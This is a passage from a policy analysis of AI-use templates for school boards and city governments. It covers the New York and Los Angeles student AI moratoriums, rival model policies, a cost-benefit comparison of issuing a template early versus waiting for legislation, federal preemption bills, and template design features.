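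The state education department posted its own model policy on 25 June 2026. A working group had developed it in response to a 2024 law, so the state had committed to the subject before the association published anything. According to Thurmond, the policy covers academic integrity and disclosure, limits on AI-detection software, privacy, teachers' discretion, parents' right to review, and AI literacy as a core academic skill.

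Over the year, the emphasis moved from how a board should govern AI towards what should happen in classrooms. The association's introduction to its policy does not mention detection software or a right of review for parents. The two sets of rules may differ less than that suggests, since a district could cover detection software in its academic honesty policy.

It is unclear whether the association has since revised BP 0441. The policy's introduction invites boards to adapt the text but gives no review date, and Thurmond's letter does not mention the association's policy. A board that adopted BP 0441 in 2025 therefore has to compare the two texts itself and decide whether to vote on the newer one. If the board also updated several related policies, replacing BP 0441 alone would not be enough.

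### What prompted cities to revise

Boston was among the first American cities to write guidelines on generative AI for its employees, in May 2023. Two years later it was looking to update them, according to News From the States' *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers*. Staff had changed how they worked, and in a spring 2025 survey, 60% of respondents said they used AI at least once a week, mostly for memos, emails and some data analysis or code. One department had made a 20-second video on rubbish disposal with Google's Veo 3, which did not exist when Boston wrote its guidelines. The video cost about $30, compared with a preliminary quote of around $20,000 for conventional filming.

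Lebanon, New Hampshire, released its AI policy in December 2023 and expected to change it as laws changed. Melanie McDonough, the city's chief innovation and AI officer, separates the policy, which is harder to change, from guidelines that staff can update more often. If a vendor adds a feature with too little data protection, for example, the city can tell employees not to use it without revising the policy.

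Tempe, Arizona, published its policy in 2023, a month after Boston's guidelines. A committee reviews each new tool, and the city incorporates state and federal legislation as needed. Stephanie Deitrick, who helped create the policy, said it was broad enough to apply to any technology that city workers use. A policy that broad may need few revisions, so its age would not show that the city was locked into its early choices.

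These cities wrote their own rules and have staff to maintain them, so their record is only weak evidence about how copied policies fare.

### The reversals in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts have each changed direction on AI twice. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. By May 2023, New York's then chancellor, David Banks, wanted to embrace the technology. That August, the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy.

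Los Angeles later allowed approved generative AI tools for students aged 13 or over who had completed lessons on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. New York took longer to set citywide rules. Some schools had written their own by the time the guidance came out in March 2026, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

The New York City schools guidance sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) lists grading as an example of red, research as yellow and translation as green. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers.

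Many parents objected. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of parents, teachers and students, wanted a complete halt to AI in classrooms. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" and put it on hold, and the district paused software purchases over the summer. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents' organising with forcing the policy change.

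On 2 September, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool to grade 8. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). High school students take two 45-minute lessons on AI, and up to 50,000 of them can join supervised trials of five products. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. The main exceptions are for students with disabilities, students learning English and career courses.

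New York City kept some of its March guidance. That guidance barred AI from grading, discipline and other key decisions about students but encouraged teachers to explore it for planning lessons, according to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. The current policy, set out in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, still lets staff use AI for planning and keeps it out of grading and decisions about students. The city reversed the part about what students could do, which parents had objected to most.

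Los Angeles stopped student use of AI the same day, in all grades, on district devices. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that senior administrators acted without a school board vote, in the spirit of the board's unanimous decision in June to limit screen time. Board members found out at a committee meeting. One of them, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens, the group that had campaigned for the screen limits, came to the meeting to ask for a moratorium and learned that the district had already adopted one.

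Both cities changed their rules quickly once officials had decided to, but changing the software is harder. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York was disabling AI features in 38 programs its schools already used, but had not said which ones. Officials also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, called a ban technically very difficult because vendors are building generative AI into so many products. A district may therefore still depend on its software after the policy that allowed it has ended.

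Both moratoriums are temporary. A New York advisory group of students, parents, teachers and others will make recommendations in April 2027, and a Los Angeles committee will report to its board by the end of the school year. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries to loosen its rules again, so a ban can also become hard to reverse once people have campaigned for it.

Both districts had been following their own rules, not an association's template. Their reversals show that a large district can change its AI policy within months under public pressure, but not whether a district that copied a template would do the same.

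### Five rival templates

Some campaigners have written model texts that would take a school or state in a different direction. *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School*, a three-page policy from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, accompanies an open letter calling for a five-year national pause. *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), from the education policy group ExcelinEd, is a draft state law. The table compares them with the two union texts and the Parabola Center's policy.

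| Issuer | Who would adopt it | Student use of generative AI | Evidence about the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairplay | A district, city or state | Stops for five years, with limited exceptions | Not required, since use stops |
| Parabola Center | A district | Only products that pass a strict review | Independent evidence of safety, privacy and efficacy |
| Massachusetts Teachers Association | A school committee | A moratorium, an approval policy or both, depending on the resolution it chooses | The union wants a review before a technology becomes established |
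| NEA | A school board | Allowed | Data that a tool works, or a trial that ends if it doesn't |
| ExcelinEd | A state legislature | Allowed if the vendor meets the requirements | None yet on learning |

Fairplay's text would give a district three months to stop using generative AI products in teaching. The district would not renew the contracts, and its technology staff would switch off AI features in other software. Students would have to stop using any product whose AI features could not be switched off. There are exceptions for legally required accommodations and for curriculum goals that cannot be met without generative AI. Tools that only staff use are exempt unless they process student data.

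The moratorium in Fairplay's policy expires five years after adoption unless the board extends it. Policies usually stay in force until somebody proposes a change, as Minnesota's Policy 625 does. However, five years is a long time in this field, and a district would learn little from its own classrooms in the meantime, so it would depend on evidence from districts that had kept using AI.

The Parabola Center intends its policy to follow such a moratorium. It also argues that districts should set the standards now, because generative AI products will be hard to remove once students and teachers use them every day. This lock-in concern is more about products than policy wording, and New York's 38 programs give it some support. The center asks districts with lower standards to justify them.

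NEA's sample, published in June 2025, takes a more favourable view of AI. It would commit a district to teaching AI literacy in every subject and providing fair access to the tools. If there is no research on a tool, the district can try it while collecting evidence, under an agreement to stop if the results are poor. A committee would evaluate the tools at least once a year. The next year, NEA's Massachusetts affiliate was calling for a moratorium. The affiliate's toolkit also includes a sample letter demanding that districts bargain over AI. If a union wins a contract clause this way, a school committee could not change it by its own vote, so the clause could be harder to replace than any of the policies.

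ExcelinEd puts most of the duties on vendors, who would keep records of students' conversations with chatbots, report serious safety or privacy incidents within 72 hours, and assess each product's impact before schools use it and every year afterward. The state would review its evaluation framework at least every two years. The Parabola Center treats educational efficacy as a condition of use, but ExcelinEd's section on it is "intentionally left blank", perhaps for each state to fill in.

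The five rivals are not fully independent of one another. Fairplay helped develop the Parabola Center's policy, and the Massachusetts union and Schools Beyond Screens were among the groups consulted. The same organisations can therefore support a moratorium in one district and strict vetting in another.

It is hard to find a district that has adopted any of these texts. The Parabola Center credits local advocacy for the bans in New York and Los Angeles but names no district using its own policy. The Student-First policy was still news on 30 November 2026, when Wintersmith and Rath interviewed the center's director for *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools* (2026). Like Fairplay's moratorium, New York's switches off AI features and makes exceptions for disabled students, but it lasts one year instead of five and stops at grade 8. In Chicago, school board candidates were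 signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). For now, the rivals' influence is more visible in campaigns than in the wording of adopted policies.

### Are small districts stuck, or is it too early?

One reading of this record is that large districts revise their policies when people contest them, while small districts keep whatever they copied. New York and Los Angeles fit the first half. Their size attracts campaigners and reporters, and they have staff who can write a new policy quickly. Small districts get less attention and have fewer such staff.

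The second half is mostly conjecture. National news outlets reported the reversals in the two big cities within hours, but a rural board that amends its AI policy records the change only in its minutes, so small districts may be revising their policies without anyone outside noticing. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of conflict, because both city districts were huge and both faced organised parents. A small district with an active campaign might change just as fast. The Massachusetts toolkit could help to separate the two, since the union has members across the state. Tuohy (2026), in *HWRSD School Committee shares viewpoints on AI use*, reported that school committee members in the Hampden-Wilbraham district were stating their positions on AI in November 2026.

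Alternatively, three years may be too short to see lock-in. Most of the templates are newer than that, and few boards would have replaced such new texts even if changing them were easy. Issuers of government bonds took about three years to correct the pari passu clause, even though the problem was known and expensive. Lock-in also requires a better alternative, which nobody has yet shown for most AI rules.

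The second reading is the stronger one for now, if only because the first depends on small districts that nobody has followed.

A count of policies at a single date cannot show how often AI templates are revised, rejected or replaced. EdSurge's *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* rated the policies of 122 districts, charter schools and individual schools on a five-level scale, where level five bans students from using AI. Rating the same 122 each year would show which of them changed their rules. But a researcher would also need to know which policies came from a template, when the template changed and how large each district was.

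Tennessee may already have most of this information in its districts' yearly filings, which should give three rounds to compare. A researcher could find the districts that copied the association's text, group them by size and check how many had changed it by 2026.

A hypothetical example shows how soon a difference in revision rates could appear. If 100 small districts copied the template in 2024 and 10% of those still using the original text revised it each year, 19 would have done so after two years and 41 after five. At 2% a year, the figures would be 4 and 10. Two years might therefore be enough to tell slow revision from almost none. But many boards review their policies on a fixed cycle, such as the three years that Minnesota's association recommends. They could all leave the text alone for two years and revise it in the third, so data from the first two years would not distinguish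 them from boards that had locked in the template.

A better test is how boards responded once they had a reason to act. The 2025 appeals court ruling on the dyslexic student came from Tennessee, and the June 2024 template did not mention special education. If large districts have since added a clause on it and small ones have not, that supports the first reading, provided the small ones had not covered the subject in another policy. If the association revised its template and small districts followed within a year, then copying did not lock them in. If hardly any district of any size responded, it may be because few people reread their AI policies, which more time alone won't fix. The filings due in July 2027 will be the first to cover a full three-year cycle.

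## When to issue a template and when to wait for legislation

An association has to choose when to issue a template before it can know how many members will keep the text up to date. If a school boards association publishes an AI policy this winter, its members can have rules by the spring. If it waits for the legislature, staff and students will probably keep using AI without rules for another year or two. But members that adopt early may soon have to replace the text, and some may never do so.

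### The case for issuing early

People often start using AI at work before their employer has rules for it, as happened in California courts that were waiting for a model policy. Fewer than 2% of local governments were deploying AI across departments, according to a survey by Euna Solutions, which sells software to public bodies, reported in Smart Cities Dive. But most of the Pennsylvania officials whom Silva and colleagues surveyed were already using generative AI for work. Employees like them need a staff policy whether or not their town has officially deployed AI.

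Respondents to Euna's survey also named the lack of clear state and federal guidance among the biggest hurdles to adopting AI. A template might therefore lead some governments to adopt AI sooner, which is a benefit only if they use it well.

Legal scholars would class a template as soft law, meaning standards that guide behaviour without binding anyone. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that soft law is easier to agree on than binding law, and easier to adjust when nobody knows how a rule will turn out. It can also be a step towards binding law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has made a similar case for using soft law to govern AI, because the technology changes faster than legislatures can act.

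Marchant accepts that soft law is hard to enforce. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes on AI for *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and only about 30% mentioned any means of enforcing or implementing them. A template is easier to enforce than a statement of principles, because a school board can make it binding on its own staff.

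David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Supporters of early templates can cite New York's schools, which have to switch off AI features in software they already use, as an example of the difficulty of acting late. Opponents can reply that little is known at the start.

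Collingridge's answer to this dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that an early mistake does little harm. By this reasoning, when an association issues a template matters less than how much its members will build on it.

A period without rules also has drawbacks. In July 2026, the office of Rep. Lori Trahan collected reactions to her federal AI bill in *What They're Saying*. In it, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute raised this worry when it asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. An association that waits for a law before issuing a template accepts a similar period without rules.

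### The case for waiting

The simplest argument for waiting is that nobody has tested the rules, which is the concern behind *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. In reactions that Trahan's office collected, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, made the related argument that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and that independent verifiers would do better.

Freedman was talking about laws, and his objection probably applies to them more than to templates, since an association can usually change its text faster than a legislature can. The advantage of a law is that everyone it covers has to comply when the legislature amends it.

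Early adopters may also have to rewrite their policies when a later rule covers the same ground. California's courts avoided this for the labelling of AI output only because their model policy happened to be stricter than the rule that followed.

Waiting for a law does not guarantee stability either. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Anyone who had prepared for the 2024 act had to reconsider that work.

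Thilo Hagendorff (2020) raised a further, political objection to voluntary rules in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, arguing that companies' ethics guidelines can give legislators the impression that no law is needed. Some evidence suggests that firms act to forestall regulation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where environmental groups had more members.

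The objection is weaker for school boards associations, which have no AI products to protect from regulation. Ohio's association had a template before the state required AI policies, and California's task force wrote a model before the courts got a binding rule, so a template doesn't always prevent a law, but it may affect what the law covers. If Tennessee's association had been unable to write a template, legislators there might have had to write some of the rules themselves.

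### A simple comparison

An association can compare the two choices with a short calculation for its average member:

gain from issuing now = b × t

cost of issuing now = p × (s + n × L)

Here b is the benefit of having the template for a year, and t is the number of years the member would otherwise wait. The chance that a law then forces a change is p, and s is the switching cost. The share of adopters who never update is n, and L is how much each of them loses by keeping the old text.

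The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a template's benefit is 10 a year and the law is two years away, so the gain from issuing it now is 10 × 2 = 20. There is a 50% chance that the law forces a change. If it does, the loss from switching is 8, and the 40% of adopters who never update lose 20 each. The expected loss is 0.5 × (8 + 0.4 × 20) = 8, which is less than the gain, so the association should issue the template now. The table shows the result when one number changes at a time.

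| What changes | Gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 8 | Issue now |
| The law is certain to force a change | 20 | 16 | Issue now |
| No adopter ever updates | 20 | 14 | Issue now |
| The law is six months away | 5 | 8 | Wait |
| Switching costs 60 | 20 | 34 | Wait |

If the other numbers stay the same, waiting is better when switching costs more than 32 or the law is less than about ten months away. If switching costs little, it is better to issue the template now, even when the law is certain to force a change.

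The formula is crude because it counts the switching cost for every adopter, including those who never update. Leaving them out lowers the cost from 8 to 6.4, or from 34 to 22 when the switching cost is 60. In the second case, waiting is still better, but only slightly. The formula also assumes that members adopt the template on the day it appears. If they take nine months on average, the gain falls from 20 to 12.5.

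A larger omission is what an association could learn by waiting. If other states try different rules in the meantime, a later template could be better. But this works only if some bodies act early and somebody compares the results, so it fails if every association waits for the others.

### How good the evidence is for each number

The factors with the most evidence are how soon a law will arrive and how likely it is to force a change, because bills and mandates are public. But many mandates would not force a district to rewrite an existing policy. Tennessee's mandate did not specify what a policy had to contain, so a board that already had one could usually have filed it unchanged. A forced change is more likely in states such as Idaho and Virginia, where local policies have to follow state guidance.

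There is hardly any direct evidence on the yearly benefit of an AI policy. Nobody seems to have compared similar towns or districts with and without one. The closest evidence is Jansa's remark that even a copied organ donor law brings most of the benefit. This supports issuing a template early, but a rule for registering donors is easier to judge than a rule for using chatbots.

Evidence on switching costs comes mainly from other fields, such as railways and government bonds. An association could estimate them for its own template by asking a few members what they would have to retrain, renegotiate or rewrite if it changed.

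The share of adopters that never update their policies is unknown, though Tennessee's yearly filings could help reveal it. The harm to those districts probably varies a great deal. An outdated rule on labelling newsletters does almost no harm, while a policy that overlooks special education could contribute to a lost lawsuit.

### Conditions that favour issuing or waiting

An association has good reason to issue a template early when existing law already settles the matter, which is probably why the insurance bulletin spread so quickly. Federal privacy law also already protects student records, so a school template can forbid teachers to paste them into a public chatbot. A new AI law is unlikely to permit the practice, so the association will probably not have to reverse the rule.

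Associations can also issue rules early if they are easy to reverse. At its next vote, a school board can change who may approve a tool. A policy is much harder to reverse once it is part of a five-year contract or a union agreement. Some acts that a policy permits cannot be undone, such as a teacher giving a company a student's medical details. In such cases a strict early rule is usually safer, because a board can relax it later. But strict rules can outlast their purpose if people have campaigned for them, as parents did in New York and Los Angeles.

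How soon a law is expected matters most when the law will be specific. In Oklahoma, local policies must follow state guidance, so a full template written before that guidance could need substantial changes. Utah's sequence was safer because the legislature passed its law before the Utah State Board of Education drafted model language for meeting it. The law may still be amended, but a district that copies the model starts from the current law.

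An association gains little by waiting for a bill that contains no specific rules or has little chance of passing. A legislative session is usually short enough for the association to find out whether a bill will pass.

A town as small as Nederland, Colorado, gains far more from a template than San José does because it is less able to write its own policy. But small towns are also the least able to revise a policy, so the members who benefit most are also likely to be the ones who most often never update. An association can reduce this problem by sending members each change with a short explanation and a resolution ready for a vote. If it can't do this for several years, it should probably offer a short list of rules based on existing law and leave the others until later.

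### Does federal law give associations a reason to wait?

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general override of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast listed the main attempts of the past year as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. For cities and schools, it matters more whether an override would apply to the rules governments set for their own use of AI.

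In May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the ban. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* said it would have stopped states from enforcing laws on how they buy and use commercial AI, such as a 2024 Maryland law that bars agencies from buying AI systems that lack adequate safeguards. States could still have controlled systems they developed themselves, but most public bodies buy their AI. It is less clear whether a school board's internal policy would have counted as a state regulation. The Senate rejected a comparable measure 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

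That December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and two presidential advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The proposal may not call for overriding states' rules on their own procurement and use of AI. The order does not repeat this exemption for the lawsuits, or for a section that lets agencies attach conditions about state AI laws to federal grants. A suit over a state's own purchasing rules still seems unlikely, because the order is mainly aimed at burdens on AI companies.

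The resulting proposal, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to stop states from regulating AI development. It would let states set requirements for their own use of AI, including in "law enforcement and public education". That wording is the clearest assurance yet that school templates would remain usable under the proposed federal law.

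House bills have since become narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but let states keep regulating its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, they replaced part of it with the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two committees.

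The FRONTIER Act would bar states and their local governments from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and the reporting of serious incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists what states could keep, including general laws, protections for minors, rules for companies that use AI, and state rules on procurement and use. The GovAI Coalition's contract clauses also cover audits, but a city agrees to them as a customer and they concern the product it is buying, so the bill would probably not affect them.

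In November, Trahan went further and proposed that state laws more protective than the federal one should remain in force. Democrats will control the House from January, so her version may gain support.

The Senate is further behind. A draft there would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but negotiations had stopped by the end of September. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

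An association of cities or school boards therefore has little reason to hold back a template because of Congress. The insurance commissioners have slightly more to worry about, because their bulletin concerns private companies. The White House's plan would preserve general consumer protection laws, which the bulletin mostly restates. Colorado's insurance regulation imposes special duties for algorithms, which makes it easier to attack as a burden on AI.

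The Federal Trade Commission could also act without Congress. In July it asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. No court has settled the question, and the statement is about consumer law, so it does not affect a school district's staff policy.

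### Voluntary texts that later became law

A template can influence the law that eventually replaces it. A well-documented example is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which explain how to make websites usable by disabled people. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, published the first version in 1999 and the second in 2008. The guidelines were voluntary, but they consisted of numbered criteria that developers could test. One requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background.

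In January 2017, a federal agency called the Access Board wrote version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines into the rules for federal websites, effective a year later. In April 2024, the Department of Justice required state and local governments, including school districts, to meet version 2.1. Both rules require the middle of the guidelines' three levels of strictness. Governments that had already followed the voluntary guidelines had less work to do to comply.

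A voluntary text can also be harder to update once it becomes law. The consortium published version 2.1 in June 2018, five months after the deadline for federal agencies to meet version 2.0, and it had already published version 2.2 when the Department of Justice chose 2.1. The Access Board took 16 years to replace its first set of web standards.

Two features reduced the damage. A website that meets version 2.1 also meets version 2.0, so an agency that moves ahead still complies with the older rule. The Department of Justice also allows other designs that make a site at least as accessible. An AI template could copy the first feature if new versions added safeguards without contradicting earlier versions, at least while a law refers to the old text.

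Early rules can shape a later law even if that law overrides them. AVERI, the verification institute, said the FRONTIER Act builds on state regulations in many ways. The Act's clause on state law targets closely related statutes in California, New York and Illinois. If the Act passes, it will limit what those states can require, even though their rules helped shape it.

School templates have had less time to become law, although Ohio's state model took a definition from the school boards association's sample. An association that wants to influence a future statute has to write rules precise enough for a legislature to use. That precision conflicts with the advice to keep templates broad to make them last, so the association may have to decide which aim matters more.

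### Design features that keep a template open

An expiry date, like those in New York's moratorium and Fairplay's model, makes a board decide whether to keep its policy, but the board can renew it without much thought. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

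The FRONTIER Act has a stricter form of expiry. The commerce secretary could restrict a dangerous AI model for up to 90 days, and could renew the order only after a new finding that the danger is imminent. A school template could similarly require a short report on complaints, exceptions and new tools before the board renews it. There is no evidence yet on how well this works for AI policies. Where state law requires districts to adopt an AI policy, the template should also specify what applies if the board misses the renewal date, because a lapsed policy could put the district in breach of the law.

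Version numbers let a district check whether its copy is out of date. Lawmakers and developers have used numbered versions of the web guidelines for decades. Alexander and colleagues' finding on recently amended insurance laws suggests that adopters respond to a new version. Neither example shows that a number alone leads anyone to update. A version number helps only if districts keep it in the copy they adopt, along with a link to the current text.

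Another option is to separate principles from procedures. The board votes on a short policy, and staff maintain the list of approved tools and the instructions for using them. Minnesota's school boards association, the city of Lebanon and California's court task force have all done some version of this.

So far, the evidence for this split comes from accounts by people who use it. One disadvantage is that staff may make important decisions without a public vote. The New York guidance that parents objected to contained many such decisions, including which AI uses teachers could allow.

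A template can also offer alternatives, such as one clause that bans AI-detection software and another that allows it alongside other evidence, so that the board has to notice it has a choice. How the drafters present the alternatives probably matters, because people tend to keep whatever is already filled in. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) examines an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation rose from 49% to 86%, and many employees kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had chosen. School boards are not individual savers, but a small board with a crowded agenda could easily do the same. Drafters who want boards to choose should leave the clause blank and explain the options beside it.

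Illinois has gone further by offering a choice of templates. A 2025 law required the Illinois State Board of Education to develop guidance on AI in schools, and the resulting guidance includes rubrics, checklists and sample policies from other states and districts. McCarthy and Lecy, lawyers at the firm Ancel Glink, explain that there is no single Illinois policy that a school board can adopt. The guidance distinguishes a district-wide policy, an acceptable use policy and an informed use policy, with templates as starting points for each.

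The state is firmer about decisions that can seriously affect people. According to its guidance, AI alone should not decide matters such as special education eligibility, student discipline or hiring, and districts should document that a person has reviewed these decisions. Firmness is sensible here because a mistake could do lasting harm, while the best way to use AI in an English lesson is still uncertain.

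A menu makes it less likely that hundreds of districts will copy one mistake, but it requires more work from each district. Illinois's guidance is very long, and McCarthy and Lecy advise districts with questions to consult their lawyers. A law firm has an interest in giving that advice, but a small district choosing between templates from several states would probably need some help. The state board plans to release more specific guidance and free training during the 2026–27 school year.

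Nobody has yet published a count of which templates Illinois districts chose. Districts may settle on the same one, perhaps because it is the shortest or a neighbouring district used it, and offering several templates would then lead to nearly as much copying as offering one. A comparison with Ohio, where districts faced a deadline and had one official model, would be a fair test of whether a choice of templates reduces copying. If Illinois's policies differ in their rules as well as their wording, researchers could also compare how well those rules work.
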